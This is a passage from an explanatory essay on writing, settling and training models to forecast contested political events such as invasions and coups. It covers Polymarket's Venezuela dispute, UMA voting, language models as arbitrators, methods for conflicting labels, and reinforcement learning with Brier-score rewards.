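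A developer who had hired only the first group would have reported 92 per cent accuracy and seen no problem. AfroConfliBERT's 97 per cent accuracy in Nigeria likewise shows only that it learned to label events as ACLED's coders do. Its score would be just as high if those coders had accepted the army's account too often.

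## Writing forecast questions and settling them

The writer of a forecast question has to decide what will count as "yes" before anyone knows what will happen, whereas someone labelling a past event can read the reports first. Somebody then has to apply that rule to what happened, which may be something the writer never imagined. Both writing the rule and applying it were hard for a question about Venezuela whose central word was "invade".

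### The Venezuela question

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade shares that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A "yes" share that costs 20 cents implies a probability of about 20 per cent. In late 2025 Polymarket offered shares under the title "Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?", with several deadlines. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* reproduces the rule, which was narrower than the title. The answer would be "yes" only if US forces began an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the evidence would be "a consensus of credible sources".

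Before dawn on 3 January 2026, US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Caracas and took them to the United States to face drug charges. Quartz reports that the raid killed 75 people. President Trump then said the US would "run" Venezuela.

Many traders thought they had won, but Polymarket posted a clarification that the question concerned operations "intended to establish control". It said that Trump had made his remark while referring to talks with the Venezuelan government, and that the remark alone did not turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. The price of "yes" fell below 5 cents. Traders had by then wagered more than $10.5 million, though Brow's breakdown in *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* suggests that $2.7 million of this was on a deadline that had passed before the raid.

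The traders' simplest argument was that an army had entered a country by force and seized its president, which most people would call an invasion. SAN's *What's an invasion?* cites Merriam-Webster's definition, an "incursion of an army for conquest or plunder". This definition gives the traders only limited support, because "conquest" also describes a purpose, and one close to "establish control". A better argument relied on the rule itself. If the US removed the president in order to run the country, it arguably meant to control all of Venezuela, and the rule didn't say that control required soldiers to stay.

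The case for Polymarket's ruling is that the rule referred to a "portion" of Venezuela and specified whose land was whose, so it was apparently about territory, and the troops left without trying to hold any. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls the dispute an honest case of ambiguous rules, and notes that the US government later walked back the claim that it would run the country. Some traders accused Polymarket of redefining words after the event. That is only partly fair, since the phrase about control had been in the rule from the start, but Polymarket decided only after the raid that running a country through its remaining government would not be enough. The ruling seems to be the better reading of the rule, though it answers the question in the market's title poorly.

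The clarification did not settle the question, although some headlines said it had. Shares in the January contract could still have paid out if US troops had returned to occupy territory that month. They didn't, and Accrue lists the January and March 2026 contracts as settled at zero, meaning "no", and the contract for the end of December 2026 as still open, at 10 per cent.

### How the title and the rule came apart

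The rule was narrower than the title because it required a purpose, which is as hard to observe in an invasion as in a genocide. It was also broader, because "any portion" would cover an uninhabited islet. At the same time, Polymarket ran a second question, "US forces in Venezuela by...?", whose rule depended on something witnesses could see. According to Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by...?*, active US military personnel had to physically enter Venezuela's land territory. Special forces counted, but intelligence operatives, contractors, advisers and diplomatic visitors did not. Entering Venezuela's waters or airspace did not count either.

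The table applies the title and both rules to the raid and to three invented events.

| Event | "Invade", in ordinary speech | Rule of the invasion question | Rule of the forces question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers seize the president and leave that night | Disputed | No, on Polymarket's reading | Yes |
| Marines occupy an uninhabited islet and stay | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| An army lands to take the capital and is driven back | Yes | Yes | Yes |
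| Aircraft bomb military bases for a month | Usually no | No | No |

The raid did not count as an invasion, but Polymarket settled the forces question as "yes" because of it. A similar question, on whether Maduro would be out of power by the end of January, closed less than three hours after Trump announced the capture. A model trained on the invasion question alone would treat January 2026 as a month without a major event in Venezuela.

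Inside knowledge of the raid was not enough to predict how Polymarket would interpret "invade". According to the US Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*, a soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid bet about $33,000 on "yes" across four Venezuelan questions. Prosecutors allege that he made more than $400,000 overall, but he was on the losing side of one of the four questions, whether the US would invade by 31 January.

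### How token holders settle a dispute

Polymarket's staff write the rules for most political questions, but the formal decision on the outcome belongs to UMA, a separate system run by people who hold a cryptocurrency of the same name. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which the US derivatives regulator filed against the soldier, describes the procedure:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, a sum of money put up as security.
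2. Others generally have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. After a challenge, people usually spend 24 to 48 hours submitting evidence and arguing in an online forum.
4. Holders of UMA tokens vote on the answer.

The Defiant adds that a question can go through two challenges before it reaches a vote. Few get that far, because people dispute only about 1.5 per cent of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that, in one large group of Polymarket questions, the first proposal matched the final settlement at least 99.7 per cent of the time in each month from September to November 2025. Most questions are about things like sports results, though, so these figures are little guide to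 questions about invasions.

Voters in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority, so each voter does best by voting the way they expect the others to. Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, explains that the system often works because the truth is a Schelling point, an obvious answer that strangers can expect each other to pick. When the truth isn't obvious, voters look for another signal. Astral Codex Ten says they practically always follow Polymarket's own recommendation when there is one, so Polymarket can in effect interpret the unclear rules it wrote.

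Critics object that a few people hold most of the votes. The five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes when *SoK* appeared, and the largest 13 held more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a decision. One person can own several wallets, so concentration may be even higher. Voters can also bet on the questions they decide. A Wall Street Journal analysis, which Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises, linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

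The clearest failure was a Polymarket question about a deal over Ukraine's minerals. In February 2025 the US and Ukraine seemed to have reached an agreement, but UMA's voters decided that it wasn't a full one, and it soon collapsed. According to Astral Codex Ten, traders holding "yes" shares tried again in March to get the question settled as "yes", when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the vote, and switched the recommendation to "yes". The final vote was 99 per cent "yes".

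A near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that a ruling is right, because voters who expect to lose money by dissenting will join a majority that they think is wrong. In June 2026, 98.6 per cent of voting power backed "no" on whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by the end of May, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Some traders protested, and we can't judge from the size of the majority whether they had a good case.

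UMA's defenders can reply that token holders want people to trust the system, because their tokens lose value if nobody uses it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the mineral deal was the only real breakdown among the best-known disputes of the period. The others came from unclear rules, which would have troubled an honest judge too. A forecaster can still use UMA's rulings, provided the label reads "UMA ruled no" and not just "no".

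### Language models as judges of disputes

A language model has no crypto tokens at stake, so it might be a more impartial judge. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected 558 Polymarket events that users had disputed and tested five models on the 259 that had reached a final settlement. They gave each model web access, asked it three times how each question should settle, and used its majority answer.

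| Model | Agreement with the final settlement |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% |

The models' prompt included an instruction to use only information from before UMA's decision. A model that did not follow it could have found the ruling online, which would have inflated its score.

High agreement with a vote also doesn't show that a model is accurate about the event. Suppose voters apply the rule correctly in 90 of 100 disputes, and a model agrees with them in 90. The model is right in all 100 if its ten disagreements are the cases the voters got wrong, but in only 80 if they are all cases the voters got right, because it then repeats the voters' ten mistakes and adds ten of its own. Even applying the rule perfectly would not have settled whether the US had invaded Venezuela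 in the ordinary sense.

Many disputes are also relatively easy to settle. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 53.93 per cent ended in "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the rule allowed one. Settling these disputes often depends more on checking dates than on interpreting the question. Wen and colleagues don't separately report the models' agreement on disputes about meaning, which could be well below 89 per cent if their 259 cases include many "too early" disputes.

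Wen and colleagues then tested whether models could predict which questions people would dispute. They mixed 549 disputed questions with 549 undisputed ones and showed four models the rules and dates. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 per cent of the time and identified only a third of the disputed questions. GPT-4o was right 40 per cent of the time.

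They conclude that wording is not decisive and that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports. The Venezuela case partly supports this, since the rule looked clear enough until a raid occurred that its terms neither clearly included nor excluded. But the test combined disagreements about meaning with premature proposals, which have little to do with wording. A fairer test would include only the disagreements about meaning. Until then, a question's author shouldn't assume that nobody will dispute the outcome just because a model approved the wording.

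Kota gave three models from different companies the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market whose staff decide the outcomes. When the models voted independently, with confident answers given more weight, their combined answer matched Kalshi's decision 83.43 per cent of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When they debated first, the figure fell to about 76 per cent, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that others had argued confidently.

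When all three models were confident and agreed, which happened on 47 per cent of the questions, they matched Kalshi 97.87 per cent of the time. This implies they matched it only about 70 per cent of the time on the rest. Kota proposes settling the unanimous cases automatically and sending the others to people. This is sensible for sports and finance but riskier for a contested category, since the models tend to make the same mistakes and might all be confident in the same unstated definition of "genocide".

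### Writing and settling questions automatically

Programs can also write the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. A language-model agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions for each text, and another agent rewrote each one with precise resolution criteria. This gave 14,073 drafts. Further agents graded every draft on quality, ambiguity and whether a program could settle it. The system kept only drafts with the top grade on all three, and removing duplicates left 1,499.

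After the deadlines passed, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert then checked 100 at random and concluded that three should have been annulled and that the models had settled four wrongly. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9 per cent of the questions need annulment (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 8.4) and that 4.9 per cent of the settlements are wrong (1.6 to 9.8). They say their questions are better than those on Metaculus, which has annulled about 8 per cent, but the interval for their own annulment rate includes 8 per cent, so the advantage isn't certain.

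The program had most trouble confirming that something had not happened. It is easy to confirm that the US has not attacked Greenland, because an attack would be front-page news. But checking whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list required searching the list itself, and the Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as a "no". The same mistake would be dangerous with massacres in places that reporters can't enter, because those massacres might not appear in search results.

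#### What the filter may remove

All three questions that had to be annulled failed because data were missing, not because people disagreed about a word. This could mean that the ambiguity filter worked well, or that it deleted most of the questions about genocide, coups and invasions, which are hard to make unambiguous. The final set has 121 questions on diplomacy over the Gaza war. The published examples ask whether at least ten hostages will be released alive, how many aid trucks will be collected from the crossings and whether New Zealand will recognise Palestine, but none asks about genocide or famine.

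Other researchers make a similar selection by hand. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied how early Polymarket's prices signal conflict. From 3,686 markets, they kept those that had settled as "yes" and that a single report could settle, such as a report of an air strike. They dropped events that depended on statements or maps. This was reasonable, because they needed to date each event to the hour, but their results apply only to events that are easy to recognise.

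No published study appears to have measured how many contested events such filters remove. Bosse and colleagues give no breakdown of the 12,574 drafts they discarded. Anyone with the drafts could count those that contain a contested word and compare their survival rate with that of the rest. If 300 drafts contained one and six of those survived, the rate would be 2 per cent, against about 11 per cent for the other drafts. The count should start from the rough questions, because the rewriting agent may already have turned "Will there be a genocide?" into a question about deaths. The new question could be better, but a forecaster's score on it wouldn't measure how well the forecaster predicts genocide.

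### A drafting procedure

The disputes above suggest a way to write questions about contested categories.

1. Name acts that a witness could see, such as soldiers setting foot in another country. If purpose matters, say what will count as evidence of it, for example that troops hold a town for seven days. Avoid words that no one can verify by the deadline. According to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, traders disputed in June 2026 whether an interim deal between the US and Iran met a rule that required a "permanent" end to hostilities. "No strikes for 90 days" would have been checkable.
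2. Name the resolver and its sources, with a substitute in case they fail. One Polymarket question relied on a research institute's maps of the war in Ukraine. Hours before it settled, the map showed Russian forces holding the town of Myrnohrad, which they had not captured. Polymarket settled the question as "yes", and the institute later called the change unapproved. A rule that required a second source, or the same map a week later, would have prevented this.
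3. Separate "Will X happen?" from "Will body B call it X?" Whether an army will kill at least 1,000 civilians in a region next year is one question. Whether the International Court of Justice will find that it committed genocide is another, and needs a deadline many years later.
4. Say what happens if the result is still in dispute at the deadline. A Polymarket question on further US strikes in Venezuela, which Polymarket Explorer's *Another US strike on Venezuela by...?* reproduces, would settle as "no" if nobody could confirm a strike's date within two days of the deadline, even if confirmation came later. That lets a market pay out promptly, but it puts a false "no" in the record. A data set can use "disputed" instead and leave the case out of the score.
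5. Fix the rule before the question opens, including which version of the evidence counts. Kalshi once settled a question about the audience for the Oscars on the first figures in the *New York Times*, which the paper raised the next day. If a rule turns out to be unclear, put the improved wording in a new question and record the date of any clarification to the old one.
6. Test the title against the rule. Show some people only the title and others only the rule, and ask both groups about the same imagined events. If a night raid is an invasion to one group and not to the other, change the title. "Will US forces try to take and hold Venezuelan territory?" would have been duller than "Will the U.S. invade Venezuela?" and much closer to the rule.

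Language models are useful for inventing the test events because they can list hundreds of unusual cases. Their lists will still miss some cases, so the resolver needs some discretion, and the rule should specify who has it.

It also helps to ask the same question with several deadlines. Fan and colleagues report that a week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, the price of "yes" was 20 cents for a strike by the end of February and 75 cents for one by the end of December. Someone who saw only the February price would have thought traders considered a strike unlikely, when they mainly doubted it would come so soon.

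### Rewriting a question about a coup

"Will there be a coup in Kestria in 2027?" is a poor question because published lists of coups define the word differently, and it doesn't specify which definition applies or who decides. These three questions could replace it.

*Will serving Kestrian soldiers publicly announce in 2027 that the president no longer holds power?* A broadcast or written statement counts, even if the president stays in power or secretly agreed to it. The answer is "yes" if at least two of Reuters, AP and AFP report the announcement by 14 January 2028. If the agencies disagree about whether the speakers were soldiers, the result is "disputed".

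*Will someone else be acting as head of state a week after such an announcement?* The answer is "yes" if at least two of the same agencies report that another person signed decrees or appointed ministers as head of state between the seventh and fourteenth days after the announcement. If the president also did so in that period, the answer is "disputed". If there was no announcement in 2027, the answer is "no".

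*Will the Cline Center list a 2027 coup or attempted coup in Kestria?* The question resolves according to the first version of the Center's list released in 2029, or the corrected version if the Center withdraws the first within 30 days. An entry that the Center marks only as a conspiracy doesn't count. If no version appears in 2029, the question is void.

The answers differ in informative ways:

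| Event in Kestria | Announcement | New head of state | Cline Center's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers seize the palace and rule for a year | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly yes |
| Soldiers claim power on the radio and loyal troops arrest them that evening | Yes | No | Probably yes |
| The president stages his own removal by the army | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
| The president shuts parliament and rules by decree | No | No | Probably yes |

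The three questions also make a forecaster's mistakes easier to find. A new head of state counts only after an announcement, so its probability can't be higher than that of an announcement. The probability of an entry on the Cline Center's list can be higher than both. If a forecaster gives 6 per cent for an announcement, 3 per cent for a new head of state and 8 per cent for an entry on the list, at least 2 points of the 8 must come from events without an announcement by soldiers, such as a president shutting parliament. A member of Kestria's parliament would want to know about those 2 points, while an embassy planning for fighting in the capital might care more about the 6 per cent chance of an announcement.

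## Training and scoring a model when definitions differ

If officers seize Kestria's radio station and lose it by evening, one list may record an attempted coup and another may record nothing. A builder who has kept both labels still has to decide which one the model should learn from. Averaging them works well when the sources differ because of careless mistakes, but when they use different definitions of "coup", the average can be wrong under every definition.

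### Four ways to use conflicting labels

Suppose soldiers surround the president's house until he resigns, and parliament then picks a successor. Source A counts an event as a coup only if soldiers govern afterwards, so it doesn't list this one. Source B counts any removal by soldiers, and source C counts removals by soldiers or armed civilians, so both list it. A model developer can turn these conflicting records into training labels in four ways.

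| Method | Label for this event | What the model learns to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chosen definition (here A's) | 0 | Whether A will list the event |
| Majority vote | 1 | Whether at least two of the three will list it |
| Averaged labels | 0.67 | The share of the three that will list it |
| One output per definition | 0, 1 and 1 | Whether each will list it, as three probabilities |

Training a model on one definition produces the forecast that is easiest to explain. This is the right choice when the users already share that definition, but people who use a different one get no forecast for it.

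Here, a majority vote among the three sources gives the same labels as using B alone. Every event on A's list is also on B's, and every event on B's is also on C's, so at least two sources list an event exactly when B does. A builder who chooses the vote because it seems more neutral has therefore adopted B's definition without having to defend it.

Voting can also make the labels inconsistent. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two posts containing the same insult can get opposite labels if different people judged them. Lists of coups have a similar problem because they cover different years. If source C stops in 2010, the voting rule changes in 2011, and coups may seem to become rarer even if their actual frequency stays the same.

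### What averaging does to a probability

Averaging and voting are good at removing random error. If three coders apply the same definition and each independently gets one case in ten wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). With nine coders, the majority is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The averaged labels will be close to 0.9 for real coups and 0.1 for everything else, so the builder can easily tell them apart.

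Hiring more coders doesn't help when they disagree about what a term means. If half use a narrow definition and half a broad one, the average label for a disputed event stays near 0.5 however many coders there are. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes earlier research that separates noise (sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information) from disagreements that are "genuinely subjective".

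Suppose an event in Kestria has a 10 per cent chance under the narrow definition and a 40 per cent chance under the broad one. A model trained on an even mix of the two sets of labels will learn to answer 25 per cent. To see what that costs, let q be the true chance under some definition and p the forecast. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster doesn't know how a chance event will turn out. The second term is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. It is (0.25 − 0.10)² under the narrow definition and (0.25 − 0.40)² under the broad one, both of which equal 0.0225. That is a large loss for this field. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training improved a model's Brier score by 0.025, so blending two definitions could undo nearly all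 of a gain of that size.

The forecast of 0.25 is also miscalibrated under both definitions. Out of 1,000 such cases, about 100 will count as events under the narrow definition and 400 under the broad one. A builder who tests the model on the averaged labels will miss this problem, because those labels average 0.25, as forecast.

The blended figure also depends on how many lists of each kind the builder happened to download. With three broad lists and one narrow one, the forecast for Kestria rises to 32.5 per cent.

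The correct probability of a "yes" is 25 per cent only if a single resolver will settle the question and the forecaster thinks that resolver is equally likely to use the narrow or the broad definition. The average then describes uncertainty about one person's decision, which will end when that person decides.

### One output per definition

Most research on training models with conflicting labels comes from the study of language, where annotators label posts as hateful or sad. Davani and colleagues built a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. Its early layers, which turn a post into a list of numbers, learn from everyone's labels, and each final layer learns from only one annotator's.

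They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, and on Reddit comments labelled for six emotions. A typical Gab post had labels from only three of the 18, so the training procedure ignored the missing ones. The same method would suit lists of coups, since training could ignore 1962 for a list that doesn't cover that year. On all seven yes-or-no tasks, the separate outputs matched or beat a model trained on the majority vote. The spread between them also predicted human disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

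Training one output per annotator takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of annotators. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), Belay, Ahmad and colleagues therefore grouped annotators who tended to agree, as measured by Cohen's kappa for most tasks, and trained one output per group. In one Nigerian Pidgin data set, 11 annotators formed three groups. Across 40 data sets in 18 languages, the grouped models generally did better than both the majority vote and models of individual annotators.

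A builder could use this method to find out which unstated definitions a team of coders is applying. The method would need care, because Belay and colleagues chose the number of groups partly for convenience, preferring an odd number to avoid ties. Tie-breaking rules can also reflect value judgments. In five of the African languages in their study, a two-two split between "hate" and another label counted as "hate".

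None of this research tested political events. Belay and colleagues studied sentiment, emotion and hate speech, and *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) studied the values expressed in arguments. There are several reasons to expect the results to transfer imperfectly:

- Annotators of a post all read the same words, whereas compilers of coup lists often have different evidence. Some of their disagreement is about facts.
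- Even Powell and Thyne's 457 coup attempts are very little data for fitting separate outputs.
- Both studies measured accuracy by combining the separate outputs and comparing the result with a majority vote. A coup forecaster needs to know whether each output is accurate under its own definition, which is a different test.
- Labelling a post means judging something that already exists. Nobody seems to have tested separate outputs on events that had not yet happened.

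In the nearest evidence from political science, Chin and colleagues found that poverty predicts one kind of coup but not the other. This suggests that a model with separate outputs would learn something useful, but it doesn't show how much they would improve forecasts.

When every event that meets a narrow definition also meets a broader one, the builder can ensure that the model never gives the narrow event a higher probability than the broad one. The model first estimates the chance of an event that meets the broad definition, say 40 per cent, and then the chance that such an event also meets the narrow one, say 25 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 10 per cent chance of the narrow event.

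A language model doesn't need a separate output for each definition, because the definition can go in the prompt. *Will Annotators Disagree?* describes a similar design, in which a single model receives each annotator's identification number along with the text, but warns that the number alone may not capture how a person judges. A written definition carries more information. The builder would train the model on pairs of questions about the same event that differ only in the definition and, in some cases, the answer. Without such pairs, the model could do well by ignoring the definition and judging the headline.

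### Forecasting the facts first

A forecaster can also leave the contested word out of the first step. The first step estimates the chance that something observable will happen, and the second estimates the chance that a given resolver will apply the word to it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that Kestria's soldiers will detain the president, and a 70 per cent chance that the resolver will call this a coup, the chance of a coup ruling by that route is

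0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14 per cent

Other events might earn the same ruling, so a full forecast adds up the routes:

| What happens | Chance | Chance that the resolver says "coup" | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers detain the president | 20% | 70% | 14.0% |
| Soldiers force a resignation without detaining anyone | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| The president shuts parliament and rules by decree | 4% | 25% | 1.0% |
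| None of these | 71% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 17.5% |

The main advantage is that a change of resolver affects only the third column. If a stricter body takes over and would call the detention a coup only 40 per cent of the time, that route's contribution to the total falls to 8 per cent, and nobody has to reconsider what the army is likely to do. Two people who disagree about the total can also find out whether they disagree about what will happen in Kestria or about how the resolver will classify it.

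The steps can fail separately. The American soldier who bet on the raid in Venezuela got the first step right and the second wrong.

There is usually much less data for the second step. If a resolver has ruled on 20 similar detentions and called 14 of them coups, the best estimate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. The 14 per cent forecast could then be anything from 9 to 18 per cent. The 70 per cent must also apply in the circumstances in which a detention is likely. If soldiers would probably act only after a stolen election, and the resolver is less likely to call such takeovers coups, the resolver's average over all past cases will be too high.

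Splitting the question lets the first step learn from every recorded detention, including those that no list calls a coup, which gives it far more training data than a model that predicts the label "coup" directly. People may still disagree about whether the soldiers were really holding the president.

### How language models learn from settled questions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers more than others. For forecasting, it usually works like this:

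1. The builder collects questions that someone settled after the model's training text ends, so the model can't remember the answers.
2. The model receives a question, its resolution criteria and news from before a chosen date.
3. It writes several answers, each with reasoning and a probability.
4. A program compares each probability with the recorded outcome and calculates a reward.
5. The training procedure makes reasoning that earned more than the group's average more likely, and the rest less likely.

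Turtel and colleagues used the negative Brier score as the reward. If the model answers a question four times, giving 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent for an event that doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.0025, −0.01, −0.09 and −0.36, with an average of about −0.116. Training strengthens the first three answers, whose rewards are above the average, and weakens the last. This can reward a lucky guess on a single question, but over thousands of questions the best policy is to report the true probability.

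The researchers trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and another 100,000 that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. They tested it on 1,265 later questions. Averaging seven of the trained model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

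#### A flaw that matters for rare events

A popular version of this procedure, called GRPO, also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3 per cent of forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent with this division, compared with 7.9 per cent without it. One model trained with the division gave a probability of exactly zero that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

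*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10 per cent and the model's answers already cluster there. An answer of 11 per cent scores 0.036 better than an answer of 9 per cent if the event happens, and 0.004 worse if it doesn't. The larger reward in the rare case balances the smaller reward in the common one, which keeps the model at 10 per cent. Dividing by the spread makes the two rewards equal, so the common case outweighs the rare one and the model's forecast falls. By the paper's formula, training would push it towards about 1.2 per cent.

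Most events in this field are rarer than that. A developer who copied the standard training method from mathematics, where each problem has a fixed correct answer, could end up with a model that puts nearly every risk of a coup or massacre close to zero.

#### OpenForecaster and the work of 2026

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the model OpenForecaster on questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Language models wrote about 745,000 draft questions from 248,000 news articles, and filtering left about 52,000. Each has a resolution date and a named "source of truth", such as an official announcement.

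The reward was the Brier score plus a bonus for a correct answer. With the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time, because a correct answer given with low confidence received almost no reward. The bonus cut this to about 4 per cent. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the eight-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than a model with 120 billion parameters. Filtering the questions was essential because many drafts revealed their own answers. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the study, reports that training on the unfiltered questions made models worse.

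In March 2026 the forecasting company Mantic reported a similar gain for a larger model in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. After training on about 10,000 questions, the model's score on Metaculus's scale rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models Mantic tested. Without research notes and forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points.

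Before October 2026, models were usually given the news articles they used. Two systems published that month also learn to search for them. Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates before it ends, finding its own articles each time. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Other models' forecasts also improved when they were given the articles AlphaBet had found, so it had learned to find better evidence as well as to report better probabilities. AlphaBet's test questions come from a collection that Ye, Wang and colleagues built from Polymarket in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026). All 12 models they tested in that paper did worse than the market, which scored 0.498, compared with 0.546 for the best model.

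*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Always answering 50 per cent would have beaten both models, with a score of 0.25, on these questions, which Afifi and colleagues had chosen because traders were unsure about them. Calibration improved more clearly, with calibration error falling by 31 per cent.

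### The reward is for predicting the ruling

In all these systems that learn from outcomes, the program in step 4 compares the forecast with a recorded answer. Let r be that record, 1 or 0, and let π be the chance, given the evidence, that r will be 1. The expected reward is

−[π(1 − π) + (p − π)²]

The expected reward is highest when the model's forecast, p, equals π, the chance of the ruling. Whether the event happened in the user's sense of the word affects the reward only through the ruling.

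Some of the prompts make this explicit. In *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe that anyone can run, Thinking Machines asks the model whether a market "will resolve YES". For AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues tell the model to read the criteria exactly and warn it against forecasting "the wrong quantity". That advice helps a model earn the reward, but it is harder to follow in the Thinking Machines recipe, which takes its resolution criteria from the market's name instead of the full rule. A model trained that way on Polymarket's Venezuela question would see the word "invade" but be rewarded according to detailed criteria it had not seen.

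When questions are written from the news, it is harder to see who decides the answer. Chandak and colleagues take each answer word for word from an article, so the label depends on what a journalist wrote and which facts a language model picked out. If the newspaper calls a takeover a coup, it is labelled a coup. Statistical forecasters such as ViEWS also rely on earlier human decisions, because they model events that people first coded by hand, as *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) points out.

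How much a model learns about a resolver's habits is uncertain, because contested cases are scarce in the training data. If people dispute 1.5 per cent of Polymarket's proposed outcomes, 10,000 questions would produce about 150 disputes, many of them about dates. Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60 per cent of the draft questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle them. A model trained on the remaining questions gets plenty of practice with elections but hardly any with the meaning of "genocide". When a question depends on that meaning, the model may use whichever sense was common in its original training text.

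#### When the ruling is what the user wants

A trader wants to predict the resolver's ruling, because it decides who gets paid. So does an insurer whose contract pays out when a government declares an emergency, or an aid agency whose donors release money only after an IPC famine classification. For these users, a model should learn the resolver's caution. If the IPC tends to classify famines late, the agency needs to know that the money will come late.

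A family deciding whether to leave Kestria's capital and a diplomat judging whether the army is loyal both need the first step of the two-step forecast, not the resolver's opinion. American officials avoid the word "coup" for allies, so a model trained on their findings would score well but mislead the family and the diplomat in allied countries, where the label is least reliable.

#### Rewards that don't use the outcome

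Training on market prices can reduce a model's dependence on single rulings. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses a die roll to illustrate the problem with training on outcomes. The right forecast for a six is one in six, but the recorded outcome is always 0 or 1, so a correct forecast never earns the full reward. Levy instead rewarded models for matching the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on prices removes much of the noise, but the model still learns to predict the ruling, because that is what traders bet on, and it also learns any mistakes that traders share.

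In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) excluded the outcome from the reward entirely. A second language model graded the forecasting model's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes at each stage, and gave invented facts the lowest possible mark. Their 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.151 on ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.5. On 126 Polymarket questions, it scored 0.147, compared with 0.134 for human forecasters.

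This approach seems promising for contested categories because the grader could check whether the forecaster stated a definition and kept to it, which a ruling on the event can't show. Chai and colleagues didn't test this, and a grader with its own unstated definition of genocide would pass that definition on to the forecaster. Their final scores still came from settled questions, so the method changes how the model is trained but not how it is evaluated.

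### Scoring each definition separately

A single score can hide the damage that blending does. The table gives four forecasters' expected Brier scores for the event discussed earlier, which has a 10 per cent chance under the narrow definition and a 40 per cent chance under the broad one.

| Forecast | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for both | 0.0900 | 0.3300 | 0.2100 |
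| 40% for both | 0.1800 | 0.2400 | 0.2100 |
| 25% for both | 0.1125 | 0.2625 | 0.1875 |
| 10% for narrow, 40% for broad | 0.0900 | 0.2400 | 0.1650 |

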